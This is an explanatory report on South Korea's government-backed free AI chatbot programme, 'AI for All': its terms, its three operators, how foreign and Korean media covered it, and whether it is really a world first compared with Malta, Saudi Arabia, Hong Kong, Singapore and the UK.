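# How the World Received South Korea's Plan for Free AI for Everyone

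## What South Korea is offering

AI for All (Korean: 모두의 AI, also translated "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government programme that aims to give the whole population a free AI chatbot and an assistant for public services, both running mainly on Korean AI models. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) called for bids on 13 July 2026. On 28 August it chose three groups of companies as operators, one led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, one by its rival KT, and one by Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk. The ministry has set the public launch for 15 December 2026. Foreign media and analysts discussed the programme from July to September, before the public could use it.

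Chatbots such as Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. A chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used in many different products. An AI agent also carries out tasks for the user, such as filing an application or making a booking. Models produce text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and every token takes computing time on a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. Each answer therefore costs the operator money, and heavy users cost more than light ones. Commercial providers usually cap free use and sell subscriptions to people who want more, but the South Korean plan removes the cap.

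### What the ministry asked for

Koh (2026), *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an English article on the government website Korea.net, briefly described a service that anyone in the country could use free and without usage limits. Officials gave more detail on 21 July at a briefing for bidders, which the Korean news site iNews24 covered in An (2026), *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*. The chatbot is to answer everyday questions, search for information and draft documents, as ChatGPT and Gemini do. The public-service agent is to find the public services a person needs, alert the person in advance, check whether they qualify and then file the application. Each bidder also had to propose a specialised agent that drew on its own strengths.

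An reported that "free and unlimited" use applies only to the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent. Operators may charge for specialised services and advanced features or run advertising in them. Officials also ruled out meeting the terms by adding a few functions to an existing platform. Each operator has to launch a distinct AI for All service, which may be an app, a website or something else, and may link it to its existing products.

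Under the domestic-model quota, at least 50% of a service's model use must go to the operator's qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% to models from other Korean companies. That leaves at most 20% for foreign models, which An said officials would allow only for functions that Korean models handle poorly, such as very hard reasoning or work that combines text with images and sound. To qualify, a model must meet the standard of the government's separate project for independent foundation models, whose criteria include whether the company trained the model from scratch. A company that had dropped out of that project could still qualify if its model met the standard. The quota is one reason some commentators see the programme as industrial policy.

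In return, the state supplies computing power. The operators share 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 2026. An and Jeong (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작*, gave the split as 256 for the top-ranked bidder and 128 for each of the other two. The ministry kept scores and rankings private at the bidders' request, so outsiders cannot tell which operator has the larger share. Officials considered 512 GPUs enough to start with because the operators are building services on finished models, not training new ones. From 2027 the state will also pay part of the service's running costs, with 250 billion won in that year's budget.

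Operators that receive the support are under some pressure to attract users. At a July briefing, an official said that what users notice matters more than benchmark scores in judging quality, and that user numbers would probably be the deciding measure. He added that the ministry might look for a replacement if an operator's user numbers were very low at the annual review.

### Three operators, three ways in

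Six groups applied. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, reported that the ministry compared their service plans and technical capability. According to An and Jeong, a written round covered the models, GPU use and infrastructure plans. A second round, in which bidders showed a prototype on video, covered convenience, safety and how each group planned to attract users.

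Naver, which Nam called the country's largest mobile platform operator, did not apply, so the service will open without one of the companies best placed to reach everyone. Naver has its own foundation model and already offers free AI services. It had reportedly worried that the tight schedule and the compulsory use of other companies' models would leave it too little return on its investment.

The three winners differ less in their models than in how people will reach them.

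SK Telecom will offer its service through an app and a website, but also by phone call and text message, which should help older people and others who struggle with apps. Its main model is A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the service will also use models from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research. According to An and Jeong, the tasks in preparation include issuing 83 kinds of official certificate, searching for hospitals and booking medical appointments. Seo (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡*, also described the idea of having the AI phone restaurants and offices that have no software interface for an agent to use, and make arrangements by voice.

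KT will have its own app and website too, but it also wants to put the AI inside sites people already visit, a plan it calls Ieum Inside, from a Korean word for joining. The sites include the search portal Daum, the fashion retailer Musinsa, the property service Zigbang and the price-comparison site Danawa. Someone looking at flats on Zigbang could use the AI there without switching apps, and a user of KT's app could reach Zigbang from it. KT also plans to offer the service on its television platform. KT's main model is Mi:dm K Pro 2.5.

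Kakao starts with the largest existing audience, the roughly 48 million users of KakaoTalk. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reported Kakao's promise that users would not have to install another app or learn a new interface. They would ask a question, make a booking and pay within one conversation. Kakao's partners include several LG group companies, and the service combines Kakao's Kanana models with LG's EXAONE. One partner, the telecoms company LG Uplus, is working on a telephone version, so SK Telecom will not be the only company offering AI by telephone.

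A person who wants to use all three services will probably have to sign up for each one separately. A ministry official acknowledged this on 4 September, in a question-and-answer session that iNews24 published as An (2026), *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까*. At the same session, each operator gave a target of about 5 million monthly active users, the number of different people who use a service at least once in a month, by the end of 2026. Meeting all three targets could mean fewer than 15 million people in total, because anyone who uses two services is counted twice. The services launch on 15 December, which leaves the operators about two weeks to reach their targets.

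### Why the state is doing it

Officials have given two kinds of reason for the plan, one of which concerns access. Presenting the plan on 13 July, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that everyone should learn AI the way they learn Hangul (the Korean alphabet) and arithmetic, as Jeong (2026) reported in *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다*. A week later the president's chief of staff for policy, Kim Yong-beom, called AI a basic right and not a luxury, according to Bahk (2026) in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*.

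The other reason is dependence on foreign companies. Koh pointed to the strict limits on free versions of foreign services, and to the risk that a global technology company will raise its prices or withdraw a service. South Koreans who rely on that service for their work would have little influence over the decision.

About 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI, but only about 2 million of them pay for it, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026). The government is mainly concerned with the remaining 21 million or so. They already have limited free access, so the programme offers them a looser limit and a Korean supplier. More than half the population is not among the 23 million. For those people, a telephone line or a button inside KakaoTalk may matter more than the price, because basic chatbots were already free.

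### For whom, and for how long

Reports put the number of people covered at either 51 million or 52 million, a difference due only to rounding, as the population lies between the two. Sang Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, written for the Korea Economic Institute of America, used the lower figure. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* used the higher one, and called these people "citizens" in one place and "residents" in another.

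Foreign students and workers can sign up only if the plan covers residents as well as citizens. Korean officials use the phrase 전 국민, "the whole nation", which English-language reports tend to translate as "all citizens". Koh's article quotes the government's website as offering the service to "anyone in the country". That favours the wider reading, though in practice eligibility will depend on the operators' sign-up rules.

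Kim Se-hyeon (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동* that the government would support the infrastructure for five years, which runs to 2030 if counted from 2026. This commitment is to the operators and does not specify how long the services will be free for users. The officials' explanation of 21 July separated free from paid use by function, not by date, so it does not support the idea that free use runs until 2028. Kim and Han added that the government intends to withdraw its support gradually once the services have their own users and income.

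### From the July promise to the December launch

The beta trial started later than planned. In July the ministry promised it for late September, and officials said that any operator that was ready could open its beta to the whole population. By early September the operators were talking about October, and the ministry was talking about a closed trial focused on safety. The trial began on 16 October. *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the first testers were staff of the participating companies and of public agencies. On 1 December the trial was still open only to people connected with the service, according to *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (Song, 2026). Unless that changes, the general public will first be able to use the three services on launch day.

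The ministry confirmed on 2 December that all three services would open on the 15th. They will share the brand AI for All, and each screen will show that name next to the operator's own. SK Telecom's service is called A-dot All (에이닷올), KT's is Ieum Cube (이음큐브), and Kakao's is Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사), roughly "Doctor Talk-Talk", in which users chat with a cartoon character (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV*).

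The service will be incomplete when it opens on the 15th. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the operators would add functions in stages and might not complete the service until the end of 2027. The ministries plan 46 public AI services, including tax advice and electronic certificates, with 31 due in 2026 and 15 in 2027, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"*.

Bae also said that the services, which were originally meant to match the free versions of foreign ones, had reached 90% of the performance of the paid versions. Neither Kim Dong-won nor Song named a test behind that figure, which is hard to interpret without one. Kakao's own vice-president for AI was more cautious in September, saying that Korean companies might find it hard for now to beat the American tools on performance alone and that Kakao would compete on convenience.

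At the same cabinet meeting, President Lee Jae-myung questioned whether the service should be free, the feature that had made the programme famous abroad. Bae had just listed free use as the service's first advantage. Lee replied that free was "not very desirable" and asked for a method that would not be free but would not burden people either. According to Choi (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"*, Lee reasoned that people place little value on free things and that a company receiving a fixed subsidy has no reason to try hard. Lee suggested giving people coupons to spend on whichever service they preferred, so that the operators would have to compete for them. He also proposed a "data dividend" to reward people who use the services often, since their use produces data that can improve the models.

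Lee asked his ministers to study these ideas but did not announce a price. A day later, the trade publication Telecompaper still described the aim as free access for the public in *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December*. The July terms on price still stand nine days before the launch, but Lee has said publicly that he would like to change them.

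## What foreign media and analysts said, July to September 2026

Foreign coverage came in two waves, one after the ministry called for bids on 13 July 2026 and the other after it chose operators on 28 August. The plan hardly changed in between, since the July terms already included free, unlimited use, 512 GPUs and a quota for Korean models, but foreign writers described it differently. In July the most widely carried report presented the plan as a way to rely less on American chatbots. By September several writers were calling it a public utility, meaning a service such as water or electricity that a state treats as essential and makes available to everyone on terms it sets or guarantees.

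### July: a call for bids

The earliest reports stayed close to the official announcement. MLex's *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026), from a news service that covers regulation, summarised the ministry's statement on the day it came out. Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026), from a local news site in Ohio, reported the call for bids using a story from the Korean newspaper Asia Today.

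On 15 July, The Next Web, a European technology site, called the plan "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service". Sovereign AI means a country's ability to run AI on models and infrastructure that it or its own companies control. On this reading, the quota matters more than the free chatbot because it guarantees Korean developers a market. The Next Web also connected the plan to a domestic dispute over who should share in the profits from AI. In May, as Samsung's union prepared to strike over those profits, the deputy prime minister had said that the benefits of AI must reach the wider public. The Next Web saw the free service as the government acting on that statement. According to its headline, South Korea would be the first G20 country to offer free AI to everyone.

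A day later the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus wrote in *Dél-Korea ingyenes AI-chatbotot adna minden lakosának* that the programme would make generative AI less like a subscription and more like a widely available digital utility. The article appeared six weeks before The Wall Street Journal covered the story.

The news agency AFP published the most widely republished report in July. On 21 July The Express Tribune in Pakistan ran it as *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). CNA in Singapore and Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arab newspaper based in London, used the same headline that day. AFP opened by describing the plan's purpose as reducing reliance on foreign platforms, and mentioned the digital divide only later. It quoted the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that Korean services would have to be "even better" to win over people who already pay for foreign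 ones. It also quoted a Facebook post in which Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, argued that free domestic services would bring Korean platforms users and data, and so help the domestic market grow on its own. AFP added that the government wanted personal agents from 2027 that could help people manage assets and plan for retirement.

July's most emphatic headline was PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026), published on the 29th, before the companies had finished bidding. PYMNTS, an American site that covers payments and online commerce, wrote that South Korea would provide AI as it already provides broadband and public education.

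### After 28 August: a bigger story

After the ministry named three large companies as operators, with the launch a few months away, The Wall Street Journal published *South Korea's 'AI for All' Push Gives Free Chatbot Access to Every Citizen* on 28 August. According to The Korea Times' summary, the Journal saw the plan as the first large attempt by any state to run generative AI like a public utility.

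*South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026), published a day later by the American technology site TechSpot, described the project as a test of whether generative AI can become part of a country's basic digital infrastructure. It gave more attention to money than most foreign reports did. It noted that the ministry had not disclosed the programme's total cost, and that the government had set aside about 10 trillion won ($7.2 billion) for AI in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. It also noted that the government had set no target for the number of users. The operators announced their own targets six days later.

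On 29 August, the Chinese technology site IT Home published *韩国政府计划向全体国民提供免费AI服务* (2026), which described a free service to help people book medical care, find housing and deal with their taxes. The portal Sina also carried the article. In Japan, the technology site Gigazine covered the selection, using Nam's report in The Korea Times as one of its sources.

Some smaller outlets simplified the plan. *South Korea will provide every citizen with their own AI* (Alexandrova, 2026), published on the Ukrainian site Root-Nation, refers to "the national AI chatbot", but South Korea is getting three competing services from private companies, and a personal agent for each citizen is a goal for 2027 and later. In a column for the Indian site Sify, Satyen K. Bordoloi called South Korea the first nation to treat generative AI as a public utility and predicted that the move would shake up the world of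 AI. He compared its scale to giving free AI to everyone in North East India.

These are mostly technology sites, so their coverage is little evidence of how national newspapers in Europe, India or Taiwan treated the plan. The trade press was much calmer. Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services* covered the ministry's early September meeting with the operators as ordinary industry news, including the prototype demonstrations and the preparations on privacy and security.

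Two longer pieces appeared in the second week of September. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, an opinion article by freelance writer Eric Hal Schwartz, described South Korea as treating access to AI like "a basic piece of national infrastructure". Schwartz admired the aim more than the product and advised other governments to copy the principle first. According to his headline, South Korea was already testing the service, but the trial did not begin until 16 October.

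The Korea Economic Institute of America, a think tank in Washington, published the other piece, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, on 9 September. In it, Henry Haggard called the programme Seoul's most ambitious bet on industrial policy in a generation. He used "industrial policy" to mean the state backing an industry it wants to build up, as earlier presidents had backed shipbuilding, chips and cars. He expected South Korea to deliver on time, but argued that it still had to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects people.

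Haggard's article has an indirect link to the South Korean government, which matters when counting it as a foreign endorsement. According to a note at the end, the institute distributes the material on behalf of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a research body that the South Korean government funds. The article also states that the views are Haggard's own, and his criticism of the evaluation capacity suggests that he was not simply repeating the government's case.

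### Where the reports got their information

Much of the coverage goes back to a few starting points, so the number of articles overstates the number of independent judgements.

The ministry was the main source for this coverage. MLex summarised its statement, and The Next Web worked from its bidding documents. PYMNTS linked to the ministry's English notice but took its account of the public-service agent from another site, Tech Times. The Next Web and TechRadar, writing almost two months apart, gave the same estimates of how many South Koreans use foreign chatbots: 23.45 million for ChatGPT, 8.45 million for Gemini and 2.41 million for Claude. The Next Web attributed these figures to the bidding documents, so their repetition in September does not confirm them.

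AFP did more of its own reporting. It spoke to a ministry spokesperson and took its figures on chatbot use from the market research firm Wiseapp-Retail. But everyone it quoted on the plan worked for the government, and the three outlets that carried the story added no other views.

At least two of the August reports drew on the Journal's article. IT Home named it as the source, and TechSpot linked to it. Both opened with the same three examples of the service's uses: medical appointments, housing and taxes.

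The phrase "first G20 nation" also spread between outlets. Tech Times published an article on 14 July with those words in its web address. The Next Web made the same claim in a headline the next day without giving a source, and PYMNTS repeated it two weeks later. It is unclear whether The Next Web took the phrase from Tech Times, but PYMNTS linked to the Tech Times article.

TechSpot published a questionable figure for how many South Koreans pay for AI services. It reported about a quarter, based on a government survey, and used the figure in its subheading. According to The Next Web, the bidding documents put the number of paying users at 1.8 million, which is about 3.5% of the population. The two figures cannot both describe the whole country. The higher one makes the plan look far more valuable, because it implies that a free service could save some 13 million people the price of a subscription.

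Foreign writers could not check their impressions of the service by using it, because the public had no access to it. Their articles are evidence of how people reacted to the idea and of what the government had said about it.

### Was the world watching?

On 10 September, The Korea Times covered the foreign reaction in an article headlined "Can AI be a public utility? World watches Korea's bold experiment". The newspaper reported that the plan was first received in South Korea as "another government technology initiative", but that foreign media and commentators had given it far greater importance over the previous week.

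The newspaper cited two publications, The Wall Street Journal and TechRadar. It also quoted three people:

- Luis Felipe Gutman, a managing partner at the venture capital firm OW Ventures, wrote in a post that South Korea had made AI a public utility, "like water and electricity".
- Pranab Baruah, an AI and technology policy expert, praised the country's record in getting new technology into use, but called the plan "essentially an industrial policy" because of its quota for Korean models.
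- Saurabh Aggarwal, a data scientist at the software company Autodesk, wrote that the plan could speed up adoption if it worked at scale, and that infrastructure and guardrails would matter as much as easy access.

A Reddit post about the plan received more than 13,000 upvotes. Users asked whether unlimited access could last, and worried about computing costs and privacy.

No foreign government, official, parliament or international organisation appears in the article. The nearest thing to official interest is the statement, which The Korea Times attributed to TechRadar, that other governments would be watching closely. TechRadar was quoting Nik Kairinos, the chief executive of RAIDS AI, a company that tests AI services and detects threats to them. He predicted that most governments would face the same choice within a few years, and warned that it becomes much harder to hold anyone to account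 once an AI agent acts for citizens inside public services.

TechRadar's headline quoted a prediction by Kairinos, who heads a company that sells AI testing. The Korea Times then reported his words as TechRadar's view, and its own headline stated as fact that the world was already watching.

The Korea Times also quoted from the more favorable part of the TechRadar article, Schwartz's opening, in which he called the South Korean plan bolder than anything most governments were trying. It left out his fear that state-funded general chatbots would commit taxpayers to an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also left out John Park of the startup AGI, Inc., who told TechRadar that it was "not rational" to spend money on an unlimited chatbot to compete with the commercial ones.

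None of this makes the article false, since foreign publications did write about the plan and some were impressed. But Korean newspapers treat foreign praise as news in itself, and a reporter looking for it will find the people who noticed the plan and miss those who did not. Thousands of upvotes show that the subject interested Reddit users, many of whom may live in countries whose governments are not considering such a scheme. Evidence of official interest would be, for example, a foreign ministry sending a delegation to Seoul to study the programme, or a government publishing a tender that borrowed its terms. Officials abroad may have been following the plan privately, but the article quotes none of them and so is not evidence that they were.

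TechRadar mentioned public-sector chatbots in the United Kingdom, Singapore and France. Schwartz presented them as similar ideas and did not suggest that any of the three governments got the idea from South Korea.

The South Korean government wanted attention abroad. According to Haggard, President Lee Jae-myung used an AI summit in San Francisco in July to promise that Korea would show the world how to bring AI into industry and daily life. Some of the foreign attention in September was a response to that effort. Some also came from foreign sites that drew on the ministry and Korea's English-language press, and a Korean newspaper then reported the foreign interest to its own readers.

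### How Korean papers told the story

The Korea Times contrasted foreign coverage with coverage at home, which it said had mostly discussed the plan's technology, its cost and its effect on the domestic AI industry. The newspaper's own earlier coverage supports this. Eight weeks before the "bold experiment" headline, it published Nam (2026), *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. Nam asked whether the promised chips could serve a whole country and whether the operators could afford to run the service. An official at an AI company told Nam that the timetable looked feasible, but that it was still unclear who would pay for the tokens.

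Lee Jeong-han (2026), in *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI*, wrote in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo on 5 September that the plan's success would depend on how well its services competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and on what they offered that was different. Kim and Han, writing for the Korean financial news site Edaily, discussed the programme in the context of the contest between the United States and China, and described it as a core part of the government's strategy for keeping AI under Korean control.

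The difference is probably partly because the two sets of readers needed to know different things. South Koreans will use the services and pay for them through their taxes, and Korean reporters could attend the briefings where officials explained the quota and the chips. Readers in Ohio or Budapest had no use for those details and were interested mainly in the fact that a government would offer free AI to everyone.

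Korean and foreign coverage overlapped, however. Kim Dong-won's *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (2026), published on the day of the selection, announced an "AI ladder" for the whole nation in its headline, an image as hopeful as any in the foreign press, before turning to the tasks that remained. Abroad, The Next Web had identified the benefit to Korean developers within two days of the call for bids, and the Reddit users who worried about computing costs raised much the same question as Nam.

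## Whether South Korea is the first

Several foreign reports called AI for All a first, but they meant different things by it. In July, when bidding had only just opened, The Next Web wrote that the plan "would make South Korea the first G20 nation" to give everyone in the country AI as a public service. Later in the article it went further, writing that no other G20 government "has attempted anything comparable". In September, Haggard did not limit the comparison to the G20, writing that no other government had attempted "anything close". The Wall Street Journal's claim, as The Korea Times summarised it, covered only "major" state-led efforts, which leaves open what counts as major.

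The "would make" version is false only if another G20 country has already offered AI to everyone as a public service. Haggard's version is much easier to disprove, because one example of any government trying something similar is enough.

The Next Web's sentence contains three conditions: the country belongs to the G20, the offer covers the whole population, and the state backs it. Most readers would also take "AI" to mean a general-purpose assistant, one that can help with both a cover letter and a tax form. The Korean plan adds two more conditions: no usage limit and no entry requirement beyond signing up, such as a compulsory course. The last condition is that the service is already running, and AI for All does not yet meet it.

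Any programme can be a first if the claim has enough conditions, so it helps to ask what each condition changes for the person using the service. A usage limit or a compulsory course clearly affects that person, while a country's membership of the G20 does not.

### What the G20 qualifier does

The G20 is a forum where the governments of large economies discuss economic policy. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so "first G20 nation" means first among 19 of the world's nearly 200 countries. The other 18 include the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, France and Saudi Arabia. Singapore is not a member, and Malta is represented only through the European Union. Hong Kong is part of China, but a service for Hong Kong is not offered to China's population as a whole.

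There is a case for the qualifier, since a service for 51 million people needs far more computing power than one for half a million. But it also excludes the small, rich places where a national offer costs least, and some of them acted before South Korea did.

The Next Web had covered one of the earlier cases on 17 May, in *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026), so it could hardly call South Korea the first country two months later. That may be why its July headline mentions the G20, although Tech Times had used the same phrase a day earlier.

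### Malta: free after a course

Malta's scheme, AI għal Kulħadd in Maltese, has the same English name as South Korea's. OpenAI (2026) announced it with the Maltese government on 16 May as a "world's first partnership" to bring ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of its chatbot, to all citizens. Participants first take a free course, developed by the University of Malta, on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly, and then get a free one-year subscription. Residents and Maltese citizens abroad can take part if they have an account with the country's online identity system.

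The business news site Quartz put Malta's population at about 574,250 and reported that neither side had disclosed the cost. The Next Web estimated that a year's subscription for every resident would cost roughly $130 million at retail prices, though it assumed OpenAI was charging much less.

Most residents have not yet taken up the offer. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reported that more than 29,000 people had started the programme in its first seven weeks and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription, according to figures the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, gave parliament in July. Anyone aged 14 or over could join. They had to complete three short courses, on AI basics, AI in everyday life and AI for learning, and could then choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft 365 Personal, Microsoft's office software subscription.

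Schembri gave newer figures in a parliamentary answer on 3 November, which Illum covered in *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. About 50,000 people had applied and about 32,000 had completed the course. The number who completed it equals 5% to 6% of Malta's population, but the share using ChatGPT Plus through the scheme must be lower, because some people chose Microsoft and some live abroad. Completions have slowed, with roughly 16,000 in the first seven weeks and about as many in the following four months.

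In the same answer, Schembri refused to publish the contract with OpenAI, saying it contained commercially sensitive information. He offered to show it in confidence to Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for it.

Malta disproves Haggard's claim if by "close" he meant the kind of offer. Its government made a general-purpose assistant available to nearly the whole population, and people were using it before South Korea called for bids. Haggard could reply that he meant scale and terms. South Korea has about 90 times as many people as Malta, requires no course, and promises unlimited use with no announced end date. Malta's subscription lasts a year, and OpenAI did not promise unlimited use in its announcement.

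The course makes a large practical difference. If the same share of South Koreans used AI for All as have finished the course in Malta, it would have fewer than 3 million users, well below the 5 million each operator hopes for by the end of December.

### Saudi Arabia: a rival inside the G20

Limiting the claim to G20 countries does not exclude Saudi Arabia, which is a member. On 25 August 2025, almost eleven months before South Korea called for bids, the Saudi company HUMAIN (2025) launched HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot for the web and phones. Arab News' *Saudi-owned Arabic app HUMAIN Chat launches in Kingdom* reported that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns all of HUMAIN, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had launched the company that May.

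HUMAIN Chat is a general-purpose assistant. It can search the web, understand speech in several Arabic dialects and switch between Arabic and English within a conversation. It runs on ALLAM 34B, a model HUMAIN developed in Saudi Arabia, so it also resembles the Korean plan in using domestic technology. The announcement called on "every citizen to use it", partly because the company expected the model to improve with use.

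However, the announcement does not mention a price or usage limit, or commit the Saudi state to supplying the service to anyone. HUMAIN described the Saudi launch as the first step in expanding to the rest of the Middle East and then the world, and gave its audience as more than 400 million Arabic speakers. That sounds more like a state-owned company entering a market than a government providing a public service.

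South Korea's operators also sell products, but in return for the state's GPUs they must provide the basic services free and without limits. HUMAIN announced no such obligation. The Saudi case therefore does not refute The Next Web's claim, but only because the claim includes the words "as a public service". The article's closing claim that no other G20 government had attempted anything comparable is harder to defend.

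### Hong Kong's earlier claim to a first

Hong Kong's publicly funded chatbot, HKChat, opened in November 2025. The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations* (2025) reported that it gained around 90,000 users within a week and topped Apple's local chart of free apps. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and four other institutions had set up the centre that built it, with money from a government innovation programme. HKChat is free, works in Cantonese, Mandarin and English, and runs on a model that the centre developed from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

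The centre's director, Guo Yike, said that it aimed to give residents "a good AI assistant" and that this might be the first such initiative in the world. By then HUMAIN Chat had been open for three months. OpenAI and Malta claimed a world first six months later, and South Korea did the same in July. Each of these claims can be true, depending on which details are used to define "first".

HKChat is only a partial match for the Korean plan. It concentrates on local information such as bus arrivals, weather and regulations, so it is only partly a general-purpose assistant. It was also short of computing power from the start. Users complained most about slow replies, and Guo said that computing was "very expensive" and that the centre did not have enough. He had no plans to charge users and expected to rely on donations, so HKChat had no state guarantee like the one South Korea has offered its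 operators.

### Singapore's subscriptions and other offers

Of the national offers that have opened since AI for All's operators were chosen, Singapore's is the most similar. On 16 September, a new state agency for skills and employment began offering free six-month subscriptions to premium AI tools, including ChatGPT Plus and the AI agent Manus (Oh, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*, 2026). The government had announced the idea in its 2026 budget. The offer is open to citizens aged 18 or over who have attended an eligible AI course, and each can claim only one subscription (Singapore Budget, *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*, 2026).

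The arrangement is close to Malta's, but the subscription is shorter, at six months, and foreign residents are not eligible. It offers free AI as practice for people who have just had some training.

Other agreements cover particular groups. Anthropic gave teachers in Iceland access to its Claude models, and OpenAI has worked with Greece and Estonia on AI in education. On 10 September, OpenAI and the American government announced an offer for public servants. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes free licences and half-price usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments, but members of the public get nothing directly.

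In India, another G20 member, companies provided free access to AI. In 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan, while the telecoms companies Airtel and Reliance Jio gave customers subscriptions to Perplexity and Google's AI. These promotions were open to more people than live in South Korea. But they were commercial offers, and the companies had no duty to the state to continue them.

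The United Kingdom discussed going further. Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the deal with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The story came from The Guardian. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT Plus for all*, the government never seriously considered the idea because of the cost. Because this was a discussion rather than an offer, it does not count against South Korea being first, but it does show that the idea of AI for a whole G20 population was at least a year old by July 2026.

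### Assistants for public services only

The United Kingdom did launch a service, but a much narrower one. The Government Digital Service (2026) opened GOV.UK Chat on 14 May inside the government's phone app, so that people could ask questions in ordinary language instead of searching 80,000 pages of guidance. It runs on Claude and draws its answers from official information. Users have to log in to the app and opt in. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the number of registered app users at 563,000, less than 1% of the population, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use the chatbot.

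TechRadar mentioned two similar cases. More than 60 Singaporean government agencies use VICA, a platform for conversational AI, and France has announced plans for a public health chatbot and a conversational assistant.

These services overlap with only one half of AI for All, the public-service agent, and even there the Korean plan is more ambitious, because its agent is supposed to file applications as well as answer questions. They lack the other half, a general chatbot. A person could not use GOV.UK Chat to practise a foreign language or plan a holiday, for example. Anyone who thinks, as Schwartz does, that a state should provide only help with public services may prefer this, but without a general chatbot these services do not count as earlier versions of the Korean plan.

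### Which version holds

The table compares AI for All with the five closest cases as of 6 December 2026. "Not stated" means the launch announcements and reports discussed above do not include this information.

| Case | G20 member | Who can use it | State backing | General-purpose | No usage limit | Entry requirement | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI for All | Yes | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Promised for basic functions | None announced | Due 15 December 2026 |
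| Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN Chat | Yes | Everyone | State-owned company | Yes | Not stated | None stated | August 2025 |
| Hong Kong, HKChat | No (part of China) | Everyone in Hong Kong | Public funding | Partly | Not stated | None stated | November 2025 |
| United Kingdom, GOV.UK Chat | Yes | App users | Yes | No | Not stated | Login only | May 2026 |
| Malta's scheme | No | Aged 14 and over | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Course | May 2026 |
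| Singapore, free subscriptions | No | Citizens aged 18 and over | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Course | September 2026 |

Of the six countries, South Korea is the only one whose government has promised the whole population a general-purpose assistant with no usage limit and no course to pass. If it delivers, it will be the first G20 country to do so. The G20 qualifier is hardly needed by this definition, because Malta and Singapore both require a course. It matters only if "offering AI to everyone" is defined more loosely, in which case Malta was first but is not in the G20.

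Haggard's sentence is too strong as written. Four other governments, or institutions they own or fund, had already made a general or partly general assistant available to most of their people, though none had promised unlimited use to so many. The narrower claim that South Korea is the first to promise unlimited use on this scale is also provisional, since one earlier programme that made the same promise but was reported only in Turkish or Indonesian would disprove it.

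South Korea's claim to be first also depends on services that have not yet launched. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 2 December that the three companies were still putting their services through a final review. Bae said again that the services would be free, a day after Lee had questioned whether they should be. If South Korea starts charging for basic use, its plan will lose much of what distinguishes it from Saudi Arabia's.

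## Public utility or industrial policy

The Wall Street Journal and PYMNTS called AI for All a public utility. The Next Web and Pranab Baruah, the policy expert quoted in The Korea Times, saw it mainly as industrial policy. As a utility, the plan would succeed if everyone got a reliable service on fair terms, whoever made it. Success as industrial policy would mean that Korean AI companies could eventually compete without help, even if users got a worse service in the meantime.

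### The marks of a utility

AI for All has some of the features of a public utility such as water or electricity. These services are essential, available to everyone and much the same in every household. Often a single company supplies a whole area, and the state sets the price or guarantees that people can afford the service.

It is hard to call AI essential yet, because more than half the population still manages without it. A supporter of the plan could reply that most households once managed without electricity too, and that AI is at the same early stage. This is a forecast, though it may turn out to be right.

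The plan does better on universality. Mahoning Matters reported that the ministry wants people to be able to use AI regardless of income, age or digital literacy, and SK Telecom's telephone service would suit that aim. But Democracy at Work's *Everyone's AI*, a left-wing commentary that broadly supports the programme, reported that state support for the operators ends on 31 December 2030, and objected that roads "do not have a sunset clause". A water company's duty to supply has no end date either.

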